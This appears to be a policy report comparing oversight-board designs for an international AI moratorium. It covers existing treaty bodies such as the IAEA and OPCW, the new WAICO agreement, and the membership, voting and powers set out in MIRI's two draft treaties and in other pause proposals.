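# Oversight boards for an international AI moratorium: membership, nomination and powers

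## What would a moratorium on AI need a board to do?

An international AI moratorium is an agreement among states to halt specified kinds of AI development until certain conditions hold or the parties (the states that have joined the treaty) end it. Advocates want a halt because they fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. No moratorium exists as of December 2026, but there are draft treaties, including two that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published in 2025. States also have a long record of agreements on other dangerous technologies and on shared resources. Many of these agreements have a small governing organ, generally called a board but sometimes titled a council or executive council, that acts between full meetings of the parties.

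A moratorium would mainly restrict training, the stage at which a developer produces a model by running a very large number of calculations over data. The size of a training run can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The parties can therefore agree on a training threshold, say 10²⁴ FLOP, and forbid any run above it. But nobody can see a calculation from outside the building, so a workable treaty would also cover the hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and these chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. If the parties must declare every large concentration of these chips and accept monitoring there, inspectors can count the chips.

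Restrictions on research are more contentious. Some research makes training more efficient, so a permitted training run can produce a capability that once required a forbidden one. Allowing such research makes the threshold less effective, but banning it means telling scientists what they may study and publish, which few arms control treaties have tried.

If the parties fixed the moratorium's limits and definitions once and left the rest to each government, the rules would become outdated. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. Three years after signature, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after ten years the factor would be about a thousand. An unchanged limit would then permit training that its drafters meant to stop. Definitions would also become outdated. A developer may split one large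 run into several small ones, or train an existing model further, and somebody has to decide whether to count the runs together.

A moratorium would also need a board to assess suspected violations. Suppose a satellite picture shows a large new building with its own electrical substation, and the government concerned says it is a weather-forecasting centre. Without a common body, a doubtful neighbour can accept the explanation or act on its own intelligence, which it will probably not want to reveal. The board would then have to judge when the halt can end. The governments and companies with most to gain from resuming will be inclined to think that a condition such as "reliable methods of control exist" has been met.

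Some arms control treaties have operated without an independent board. The United States and the Soviet Union took disputes over their 1972 missile agreements to a joint commission, with no third party to judge between them. That was tolerable because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites would reveal much less about a training run inside an ordinary data centre. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has neither inspectors nor a governing board, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme while a party to it. Inspectors might also have missed the programme, but the convention gave no body the job of looking for it.

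### Implementing, regulating and assessing

A board would have three jobs, and much of the argument about who should sit on it comes from treating them as one.

Implementing means applying the rules as they stand. Suppose a party declares a new data centre with 20,000 AI chips, intended for hospitals and weather services. Someone must decide what monitoring is enough for that site and by when it must be working.

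Regulating means changing the rules within the limits the treaty sets. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computation, for example, the board would decide whether to lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP for every party.

Assessing means finding out what happened and judging it. For example, a board might have to determine whether the electricity that an undeclared site drew in March was used for a run above the threshold. Judging whether the conditions for ending the halt are met is also assessment, but ending the halt is regulation because it changes the rules.

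These jobs have different requirements. Implementing decisions are numerous and mostly small, and delay does more harm than an occasional mistake. A regulating decision binds governments to something they did not originally sign, so they will want a say in it, and perhaps a way out. Assessment depends on evidence, and a vote among states with a stake in the result is a poor way to establish facts. Giving all these jobs to the same people is also risky. A majority that finds a violation embarrassing could change the limit so that it no longer counts as one, and an official whose findings lead directly to penalties will come under pressure to find no violations. But complete separation would also cause problems, since whoever sets the limits needs to know what the inspectors are seeing. The people who do any of this work, whether diplomats, independent experts or inspectors, are the treaty's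 overseers.

### The organs of a treaty body

Treaty bodies usually divide the work among four organs. The plenary, a meeting of all parties often held once a year, elects the board, approves the budget and makes the decisions that governments will not delegate. The board is small enough to meet at short notice. The secretariat is the permanent staff under a director-general, and it normally includes any inspectors the treaty provides for. A scientific panel advises the others on what the technology can do and whether the limits still make sense.

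Parties declare the number, location and purpose of their chips to the secretariat, which checks the declarations, visits sites and reports anomalies to the board. The board can ask the party for an explanation, order further steps or take the matter to the plenary. Under some treaties it can also make a referral, a formal report of a violation to a higher body, usually the UN Security Council. Authority runs in the opposite direction, with the plenary providing the mandate and money and the board instructing the staff. The scientific panel is somewhat outside this chain, and its influence depends a good deal on whether the plenary must wait for its advice before voting or may ignore it.

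Treaties differ more in the choices made within this outline than in the outline itself. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists the main choices as membership, scope, the distribution of votes, the voting rule and forms of selective representation such as permanent seats. Four existing bodies have made these choices very differently, and each has a long enough record to learn from.

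The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. Its inspectors count and measure material at declared sites. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can report that state to the UN Security Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The convention bans an entire class of weapon for every party, and OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could be converted to military use. The OPCW is therefore a useful precedent for inspecting data centres, most of which do harmless work.

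Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its meeting of the parties can change the limits on substances the protocol already covers, and these changes, called adjustments, bind the parties without fresh ratification. Of the four agreements, it offers the most experience of updating limits as the science changes.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under a 1946 convention, is the only one of these bodies that runs a moratorium. In 1982 its members voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s. They planned to review the decision by 1990, and the moratorium is still in force.

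| Body | Plenary | Board | Staff | Scientific advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | General Conference | Board of Governors, 35 states | Secretariat, with inspectors | Expert groups advising the director-general |
| OPCW | Conference of the States Parties | Executive Council, 41 states | Technical Secretariat, with inspectors | Scientific Advisory Board |
| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the Parties | None; a ten-party committee reviews compliance | Ozone Secretariat, no inspectors | Three assessment panels |
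| IWC | The commission itself | None with regulatory powers | Small secretariat, no inspectorate | Scientific Committee |

None of these bodies does everything an AI moratorium would require. The IAEA's board implements and assesses, but it cannot rewrite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which most of its inspection work derives. The parties to the Montreal Protocol regulate well but rely largely on governments' own reports for information. The whaling commission also regulates, but it leaves governments to police the whalers that sail under their flags. An AI board would need something like the IAEA's inspection access and the Montreal Protocol's ability to adjust numerical limits, and no treaty has yet given both to one small body.

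### What exists in December 2026

No existing body has a mandate to enforce a halt in AI development. The nearest thing to a world organisation for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). Every member state sits on the Council, so WAICO has a plenary but no board in the sense used here, although the Council may set up subsidiary bodies.

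The Council decides by consensus or, when every effort at consensus has failed, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 29 members, 20 must attend, and 14 votes carry a decision if nobody abstains. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, just short of two-thirds.) The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that in an organisation of three members, two could meet and one could decide. One member could decide only if the other abstained, since one vote out of two is only half, but his broader point holds that two governments could run the whole organisation for a time.

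The start is probably close. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, and Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. Those are two of the three. Membership has also grown. The Chinese foreign ministry cited 38 founding members at a press briefing on 9 November, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and the smallest winning vote, again without abstentions, would be 18.

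In *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, a 2025 commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Xu wrote that the planned organisation would have "corporate voting rights". The signed agreement instead allows only states to be members, and only members can vote. The Council may accept corporate donations if they do not distort the organisation's purposes. Xu also described a rapid response unit, which is not one of the two organs in the agreement.

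WAICO might grow into the overseer of a moratorium, but its scope, withdrawal terms and membership are obstacles. Its purposes include addressing AI risks collectively, and its functions include aligning governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras leaves open the possibility that it will one day produce binding rules. But the agreement confines it to civilian AI, which would put military laboratories out of reach, and any member can leave on a year's notice. The membership is a greater obstacle. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists 37 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The list does not include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, or the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, on which the supply of advanced chips depends.

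The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization do not present it as a way to slow AI development. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report from July, describes a platform for exchange and cooperation that would place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Its first priority would be training and technology for developing countries. Two outside observers in CEIAS's collection of expert views, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), disagree about its purpose, but neither describes a body that would slow AI development or inspect data centres. Veronika Blablová sees it mostly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, expects it to make Chinese approaches to AI governance seem normal, so that members then promote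 them elsewhere.

The United States and China, the states that matter most for a halt, have less in place. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). One proposal for the talks is that each government notify the other of serious AI accidents. This would be worth having, and governments quickly agreed on a similar duty for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But a duty to report accidents would not limit AI development, and it would leave each government to judge what counts as an accident.

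A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the chance to review them and give them "more teeth" will not come until 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a new resolution at any time, but the General Assembly cannot make one binding on a government's AI programme.

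AI companies themselves have also begun to call for a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker found that they did not help work out the details. A slowdown falls short of a moratorium, and a company can withdraw a public statement at any time. The missing details matter most because each company has reason to slow only if it can be confident that its rivals are slowing too, and that requires someone with access to all of them. Oweke complained that the companies had asked governments to band together on AI safety but then took no meaningful part when the UN discussed it.

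The American government does not want this kind of restraint, and its reasons matter because no halt could work without the United States. At the Geneva dialogue, TNW reported, it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. That argument was about regulation in general, but it applies more strongly to a moratorium, which is about as heavy as regulation gets. A training threshold counts operations, so it cannot distinguish a model that will design medicines from one that will help to break into computer networks, and every year of a halt would delay both. A treatment that arrives ten years late may be no use to people who are ill now. The country in the lead would also lose the most, because it would give up an advantage in return for promises that it might be unable to check.

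Advocates of a halt can answer that a delayed benefit is still mostly a benefit, while a catastrophe may be permanent. The strength of that answer depends on how great the danger is and how long the halt would last, and informed people disagree widely about both. A board could not settle that dispute, but it could limit the harm from a wrong judgment by exempting harmless work, raising a limit that has proved too strict and catching rivals who cheat. Taken seriously, the objection is a reason to give the overseers more discretion, because a fixed text would be the clumsiest restriction of all. Washington might still refuse to grant that discretion to an international body. Oweke called persuading the American government "an extremely uphill task", though the remark concerned only a UN role beyond "convening blunt discussions".

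## What boards do the draft AI moratorium treaties propose?

MIRI's two drafts contain the most detailed plans for a board, but they differ on who should govern. In the September draft, every party has a vote in a new world agency, while in the November draft, the United States and China make the decisions. Other advocates of a halt would either leave the board to later negotiation or spread its work among national institutes.

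### The September draft: a world agency

MIRI published its first treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban superintelligence and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to apply the ban. MIRI had to design a new body, whereas the states that negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could hand inspections to the IAEA, which was already a decade old.

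*Article III* on If Anyone Builds It gives the agency three organs. The plenary consists of all parties, with one vote each, and meets at least once a year. It sets overall policy, adopts the budget, elects members of the board and considers compliance cases the board reports. It can revise the treaty's annexes only on the board's recommendation, so a majority of parties could not rewrite the technical detail on their own.

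The board has 15 members. Five seats are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The plenary elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with regard to geographical balance, and half of them come up for election each year. Each state has one vote, and the five permanent Security Council members have no veto on the board. The board decides nearly everything by simple majority, including whether to approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). Appointing or recalling the director-general requires a two-thirds majority.

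The director-general serves four years, renewable once, and runs a secretariat with seven divisions: chip tracking and manufacturing, chip use, research controls, information consolidation, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal compliance. The director-general proposes changes to definitions and safeguards, can make urgent changes for thirty days without prior board approval, and can create or disband divisions. Read literally, that last power would let a director-general close the research controls division if they found it troublesome. The board could object through its general oversight of the secretariat, or recall the director-general if it had the votes.

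All parties pay for the agency on a scale derived from the UN's, and the board sets a minimum and a maximum. Members can also contribute voluntarily to research on controlling AI and to helping other countries with beneficial uses of safe systems.

The secretariat would do most of the implementing, and the board would do most of the regulating and assessing, since it accepts or rejects new limits and handles suspected violations. Nothing in Article III stops a majority of the board from loosening a limit that an ally has just broken. The agency has no scientific panel of its own. Its technical reviews come from a division that answers to the director-general, who proposes the changes. A board member who doubted a proposed threshold would have to rely on experts at home, and many of the states likely to win an elected seat have few of them.

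### The November draft: a council of two

Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) kept much of this structure but changed who controls it. It keeps the seven divisions, the director-general's term and the thirty-day emergency power. But the parties now form a "coalition" with only two organs, a board called the Executive Council and a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body. The board's initial members are the United States and China. With no plenary organ, the board takes over the policy and budget powers that the ISIA draft gave to all parties.

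The board acts by consensus, so its two members must agree on every action. Either member alone can also veto any decision of the secretariat. Both governments must therefore agree to choose a director-general, and presumably to recall one. If the United States distrusted a director-general, China's support could keep that person in office until the term ended, while the United States vetoed one decision after another. If the two governments could not agree on a successor, the post would fall vacant, and Article III does not provide for an acting head.

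The ISIA draft centralised verification in the agency, whereas the coalition draft has the United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their existing intelligence services. The secretariat must give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. American and Chinese officials also interview researchers and supply the auditors who sit inside high-risk organisations. The secretariat still receives declarations, sets standards and coordinates, but the two countries do more of the work of detecting violations.

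Scher and colleagues justify the new arrangement partly by arguing that the governing body has to reflect the distribution of power, since the United States and China lead in AI and no halt could work without both. They also argue that an agreement adapts faster when fewer governments have to approve a change. They believe that both powers will insist on checking compliance through their own analysis, whatever an international body tells them. The secretariat would need a self-sufficient intelligence service to give states the same assurance. No treaty has ever created one, and Scher and colleagues consider it unnecessary because governments will watch each other anyway. Parallel national efforts also leave the two powers the most autonomy.

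The argument from trust is the best of these. It justifies letting American and Chinese agencies verify for themselves, but not abolishing the plenary, because an elected board can work well alongside national intelligence. The IAEA has relied on satellite images and documents from its members for decades, and its board is still largely elected.

Two governments can agree faster than fifteen, but no majority can break the tie if they disagree, which weakens the argument from speed. In the ISIA draft, the board votes on a technical change if it fails to reach consensus within 24 hours, whereas in the coalition draft the change fails if either power objects. Scher and colleagues count it as a strength that neither power can relax the agreement alone, but the same rule also prevents either from tightening it alone.

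The precedents Scher and colleagues cite do not quite fit either. Under the American–Soviet missile treaties, each side verified the other's compliance. Those treaties limited the weapons of the two sides that ran them, so no third country had to obey rules it had no part in making. The coalition draft applies the same two-sided method to an agreement meant for the whole world. Scher and colleagues also compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 member states, most of them elected, and so has little in common with a council of two.

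### What the other parties would give up

Suppose a university in São Paulo wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the prohibited level. Under the coalition draft, Brazil must report the run in advance and give the secretariat supervised access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then visit the site and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse. Brazil has no say over runs of the same size planned by American or Chinese companies.

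The Netherlands would give up more, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The board would have to approve by consensus any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between two parties in good standing. Either the United States or China could therefore block an ASML delivery to South Korea, and neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government would have a vote. The board could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

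The board can amend the agreement, so other parties could not rely on its text for protection. An amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it, and no one else has to ratify it. The remaining parties may recommend amendments, which the board must consider but need not adopt. A state that cannot accept a change may withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and after leaving it could still face protective actions, which can include force.

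States without a vote would keep some rights. Every party sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, which may give these states real influence, since much of the daily argument will be about what scientists may study. Any party can raise a concern about another's compliance or request a challenge inspection. All parties are invited to a review conference every three years, although it cannot decide anything. The board may also include selected parties in its deliberations and show them sensitive information. Only board members have to fund the regular budget.

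Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty governed by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow the two powers in accepting these terms once they understand the danger. Parties could keep using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to new ones, and sanctions might persuade reluctant states to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for this expectation, since it has 191 parties even though it openly favours five nuclear-armed states. But in return, its other parties can vote in the IAEA's plenary and compete for seats on its board,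 and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They inferred that rivals will not regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The coalition draft avoids that problem between the United States and China by treating them as equals, but India, Japan or France could object that it makes the dominance of those two countries permanent.

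Scher and colleagues intend the two-member board as a starting point. They expect that states with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, may join it, and they leave the choice to negotiation. In MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, however, the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Adding members would probably count as a change to the governance structure, which requires an amendment, so either country could block new members indefinitely.

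### Proposals that postpone or disperse the board

Even MIRI does not expect governments to set up a board immediately. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in which the United States and China first exchange information, then open secure channels between officials, then test verification methods on each other. The agreement and its organs would come only in the fourth stage. Other proposals write the delay into the treaty itself.

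*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, and the parties would then meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency to verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and do its own research on controlling powerful AI.

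Deferring the agency gets a ban into law quickly, because states can agree on a threshold without first agreeing on who sits on the agency's boards. But until the agency exists, the yearly conference may only "review" the thresholds and discuss changes. Miotti gives it no voting rule, and the power to adjust the thresholds belongs to the future agency. Governments would report their own chips and would still have to negotiate the terms on which independent evaluators could enter their territory. The states concerned would handle disputes by consulting each other. A duty to negotiate in good faith is also a weak guarantee. The nuclear powers have been under such a duty since 1970 and still have their weapons.

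A moratorium could also operate permanently without a central board. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise a computation threshold. Any developer above it would have to let them evaluate a model during training and satisfy them that it poses no unacceptable risk. If they were not satisfied, development would stop.

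Scholefield and colleagues are not entirely consistent about who would pause development. Their abstract gives that authority to the network of institutes. In their recommendations, the institutes judge the risk, while the parties carry out the pause and bear ultimate responsibility for enforcement. If governments carry it out, a government that dislikes a finding about its leading company can delay, and its rivals would have no board to complain to. Scholefield and colleagues also do not explain what happens when two institutes disagree about the same model, which seems likely once commercial advantage depends on the answer.

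The institutes are attractive because they already exist and employ people who know how to test models. The essay *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which argues for the same treaty, adds that they are public bodies and therefore independent of the mostly private companies they would judge. But they are not independent of their own governments, which matters more in a dispute between states. The essay also suggests that a developer might have to show that the risk of losing control is below 0.002 per cent a year, or one in 50,000, which it compares to the standard for nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such figures from known components and long operating records, but nobody can do this for AI. Scholefield and colleagues themselves cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

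The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an agency similar to the IAEA, created by a treaty that all UN members sign. Developers would need its approval for every deployment and for every new training run above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be allowed only if their safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI does not specify a board, a head or a voting rule. That is understandable in a campaign document, but the agency would need all three quickly. A model with a billion parameters can run on a phone, so the agency would receive thousands of applications, and somebody would have to decide which ones the staff could approve without asking a government.

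*A Narrow Path* (2024), written by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors and promoted by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries first pass laws and set up national institutions to prevent the development of AI they cannot control. This phase aims to keep superintelligence from being built for twenty years. International institutions come in the next phase, to keep these controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. An international board would then have national regulators to work with, as the IAEA does. Until then, governments would have no common body to verify that their rivals were complying. PauseAI, which also wants countries to act immediately, concedes that no country will hold back for long while its competitors continue development.

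Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead suggested more bodies in their 2024 *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. A council could make the key political decisions, a commission could give scientific advice, an agency could set standards and monitor them, a laboratory could do joint research, and a separate mechanism could settle disputes. This comes closest to separating regulation from assessment, because the council that voted on a limit would not also judge alleged violations of it. The drawback is that five bodies would have to coordinate in a field where a few weeks may matter.

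| Proposal | Who sits on the board | Who appoints the head | Who sets the limits | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA draft | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The board, by two-thirds | The director-general proposes and the board approves | No single state |
| Coalition draft | The United States and China, at first | The two together | The secretariat, subject to the board | Either of the two |
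| Miotti's compute cap treaty | No board; all parties meet yearly until they create an agency | Left to negotiation | The treaty at first, the agency later | No rule given |
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | No board; a network of national institutes | No common head | The institutes | No formal veto, but each government carries out its own pauses |
| PauseAI's agency | Not specified | Not specified | The treaty at first, then not specified | Not specified |

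Scholefield and colleagues found that the proposals also differ on the limit itself, with regulation beginning at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Because the proposals agree so little on the starting figure, who has the power to revise it matters more than the figure in the treaty.

### Is the IAEA a good model?

Much of this design work borrows from the IAEA, which many writers think is a poor model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, groups the criticisms into three and answers each. The critics argue that AI is intangible software, that states do not agree on its danger as they did about nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield proposes an agency that would promote advanced AI while making it safe, and says explicitly that it would not try to prevent development. His replies therefore need checking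 before anyone uses them to defend a moratorium.

Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible software, but he too would have inspectors watch the hardware. If trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 will need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could monitor such a run much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. AI chip suppliers are also easier to watch than nuclear suppliers, because many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59.

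This is a good answer for the giant runs that Belfield has in mind, but a moratorium would have to catch much smaller ones. He expects a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The limit in the coalition draft is 10²⁴, 200,000 times lower. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading type in 2023, would take two years to reach it. At that rate, a thousand would need about twelve days. They think governments could probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The halt would therefore depend on finding sites close to the smallest that anyone can detect, and every improvement in training methods would make the dangerous sites smaller.

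The objection is also strong on some points that Belfield's reply does not address. Hatz notes from the literature that chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and that a released model can spread in a way that uranium cannot. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of them, and inspectors cannot recall those. Both of MIRI's drafts would also restrict research, which leaves even less to inspect than software does, so the IAEA's methods of weighing, sealing and counting would be little help there.

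On disagreement about the risk, Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He expects independent evaluations of new models to provide evidence where states are uncertain. But a government can worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and still want its own companies to move faster, perhaps because of that worry. At the Geneva dialogue, the United States objected to heavy regulation, but it could still take the dangers seriously. Evaluations may not settle the matter either. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous in practice.

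The critics also exaggerate how much agreement the nuclear case involved. After Hiroshima every major government understood what the bomb could do, yet the Baruch Plan still failed. The IAEA opened in 1957, during the Cold War and more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belfield notes that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants. States can evidently found an agency before they agree on much, and let it grow. Unfortunately, a moratorium's board cannot grow that slowly. The coalition draft gives parties 120 days to locate and declare every sizeable cluster of AI chips, and a board still learning its job in its tenth year would have missed the most important period.

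Whether the IAEA failed depends on what one expected of it. Belfield says that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. These cases reflect which states stay outside a treaty, and how other governments respond when a state defies one, more than the quality of inspection. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea because it suspected undeclared plutonium, but it could not force the country to comply.

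Four exceptions in half a century is a tolerable record for nuclear weapons, but it would not be for superintelligence if MIRI is right about the danger. Scher and colleagues hold that a single breakout anywhere could be fatal. Someone who thinks the risk is serious but less extreme can settle for an agency that catches most cheating and delays the rest. Readers can therefore reasonably find the IAEA's record encouraging or alarming depending on how they judge the risk, which institutional history can't settle.

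Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. Many of the works she reviewed advise against copying any single institution. That advice seems right for a moratorium board, since the IAEA offers no model for adjusting limits.

The IAEA's work promoting nuclear power would be hard to replace in an AI moratorium. Governments accept the agency's inspectors partly because it also helps them with nuclear power and gives them a vote in its plenary. A moratorium has less technology to offer, since its purpose is to withhold the most capable systems. The ISIA draft makes up for this with a voluntary fund for safe uses of AI and a vote for every party. Under the coalition draft, most parties would get supervised access to chips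 but no vote, which may be too little for the countries whose factories the inspectors most need to enter.

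## Which states should sit on the board, and how should they vote?

Governments setting up a treaty body must decide which states hold a seat on its board by right, which have to win one, and how many members must agree before the board can act. These decisions depend on each other, because a state will insist on a veto unless it expects enough of the other members to side with it on most votes.

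### How existing boards fill their seats

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors has designated and elected members. Designated members hold their seats because of their nuclear capability and don't have to win an open election. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight areas of the world has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced state from that area. The ten usually include no state from Latin America, Africa, or South East Asia and the Pacific, so the Board usually adds three states, for a total of 13 designated members.

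The General Conference, the agency's plenary, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from South East Asia and the Pacific and from the Far East. Two more seats rotate among neighbouring areas. Most elected states must step down after one term, but the Board can, and largely does, name the same advanced states every year.

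*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) draws on the agency's archives to show that the founders argued bitterly over this arrangement. The American draft of 1955 reserved ten of the 16 seats for advanced states and producers of nuclear material. Burma feared a monopoly, and India warned of a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Egypt thought that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading uranium supplier, replied that the producers had a right to seats, since the agency could not exist without them. The first Board, in 1957, had 13 designated members and ten elected ones. There are still 13 designated seats, so the Board has grown only by adding elected members.

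African states had particular trouble winning seats. Some negotiators believed they had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would receive one of the seats not tied to any area, but Morocco, the region's candidate for that seat, lost at the first election. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to guarantee the region three elected seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. As a stopgap, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia take part with every right except a vote, which a few members called second-class membership. The amendment took effect in 1963. States that want a regional guarantee on an AI board should get it into the text, because an understanding among negotiators does not bind the governments that later vote.

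Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, regional groups put forward the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council, and the plenary elects them for two years. Every party has the right to serve in rotation, and no seats are designated in the IAEA's sense. But each region should, "as a rule", give some of its places to the states with the largest chemical industries, according to published international data.

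| Region | Seats | Places meant for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | none |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

For most of the big producers, this works as well as a permanent seat. OPCW's *Executive Council* page lists the United States, China, Japan, Germany, India and Brazil among the members for 2024–25. Russia is not on the list, although it has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe.

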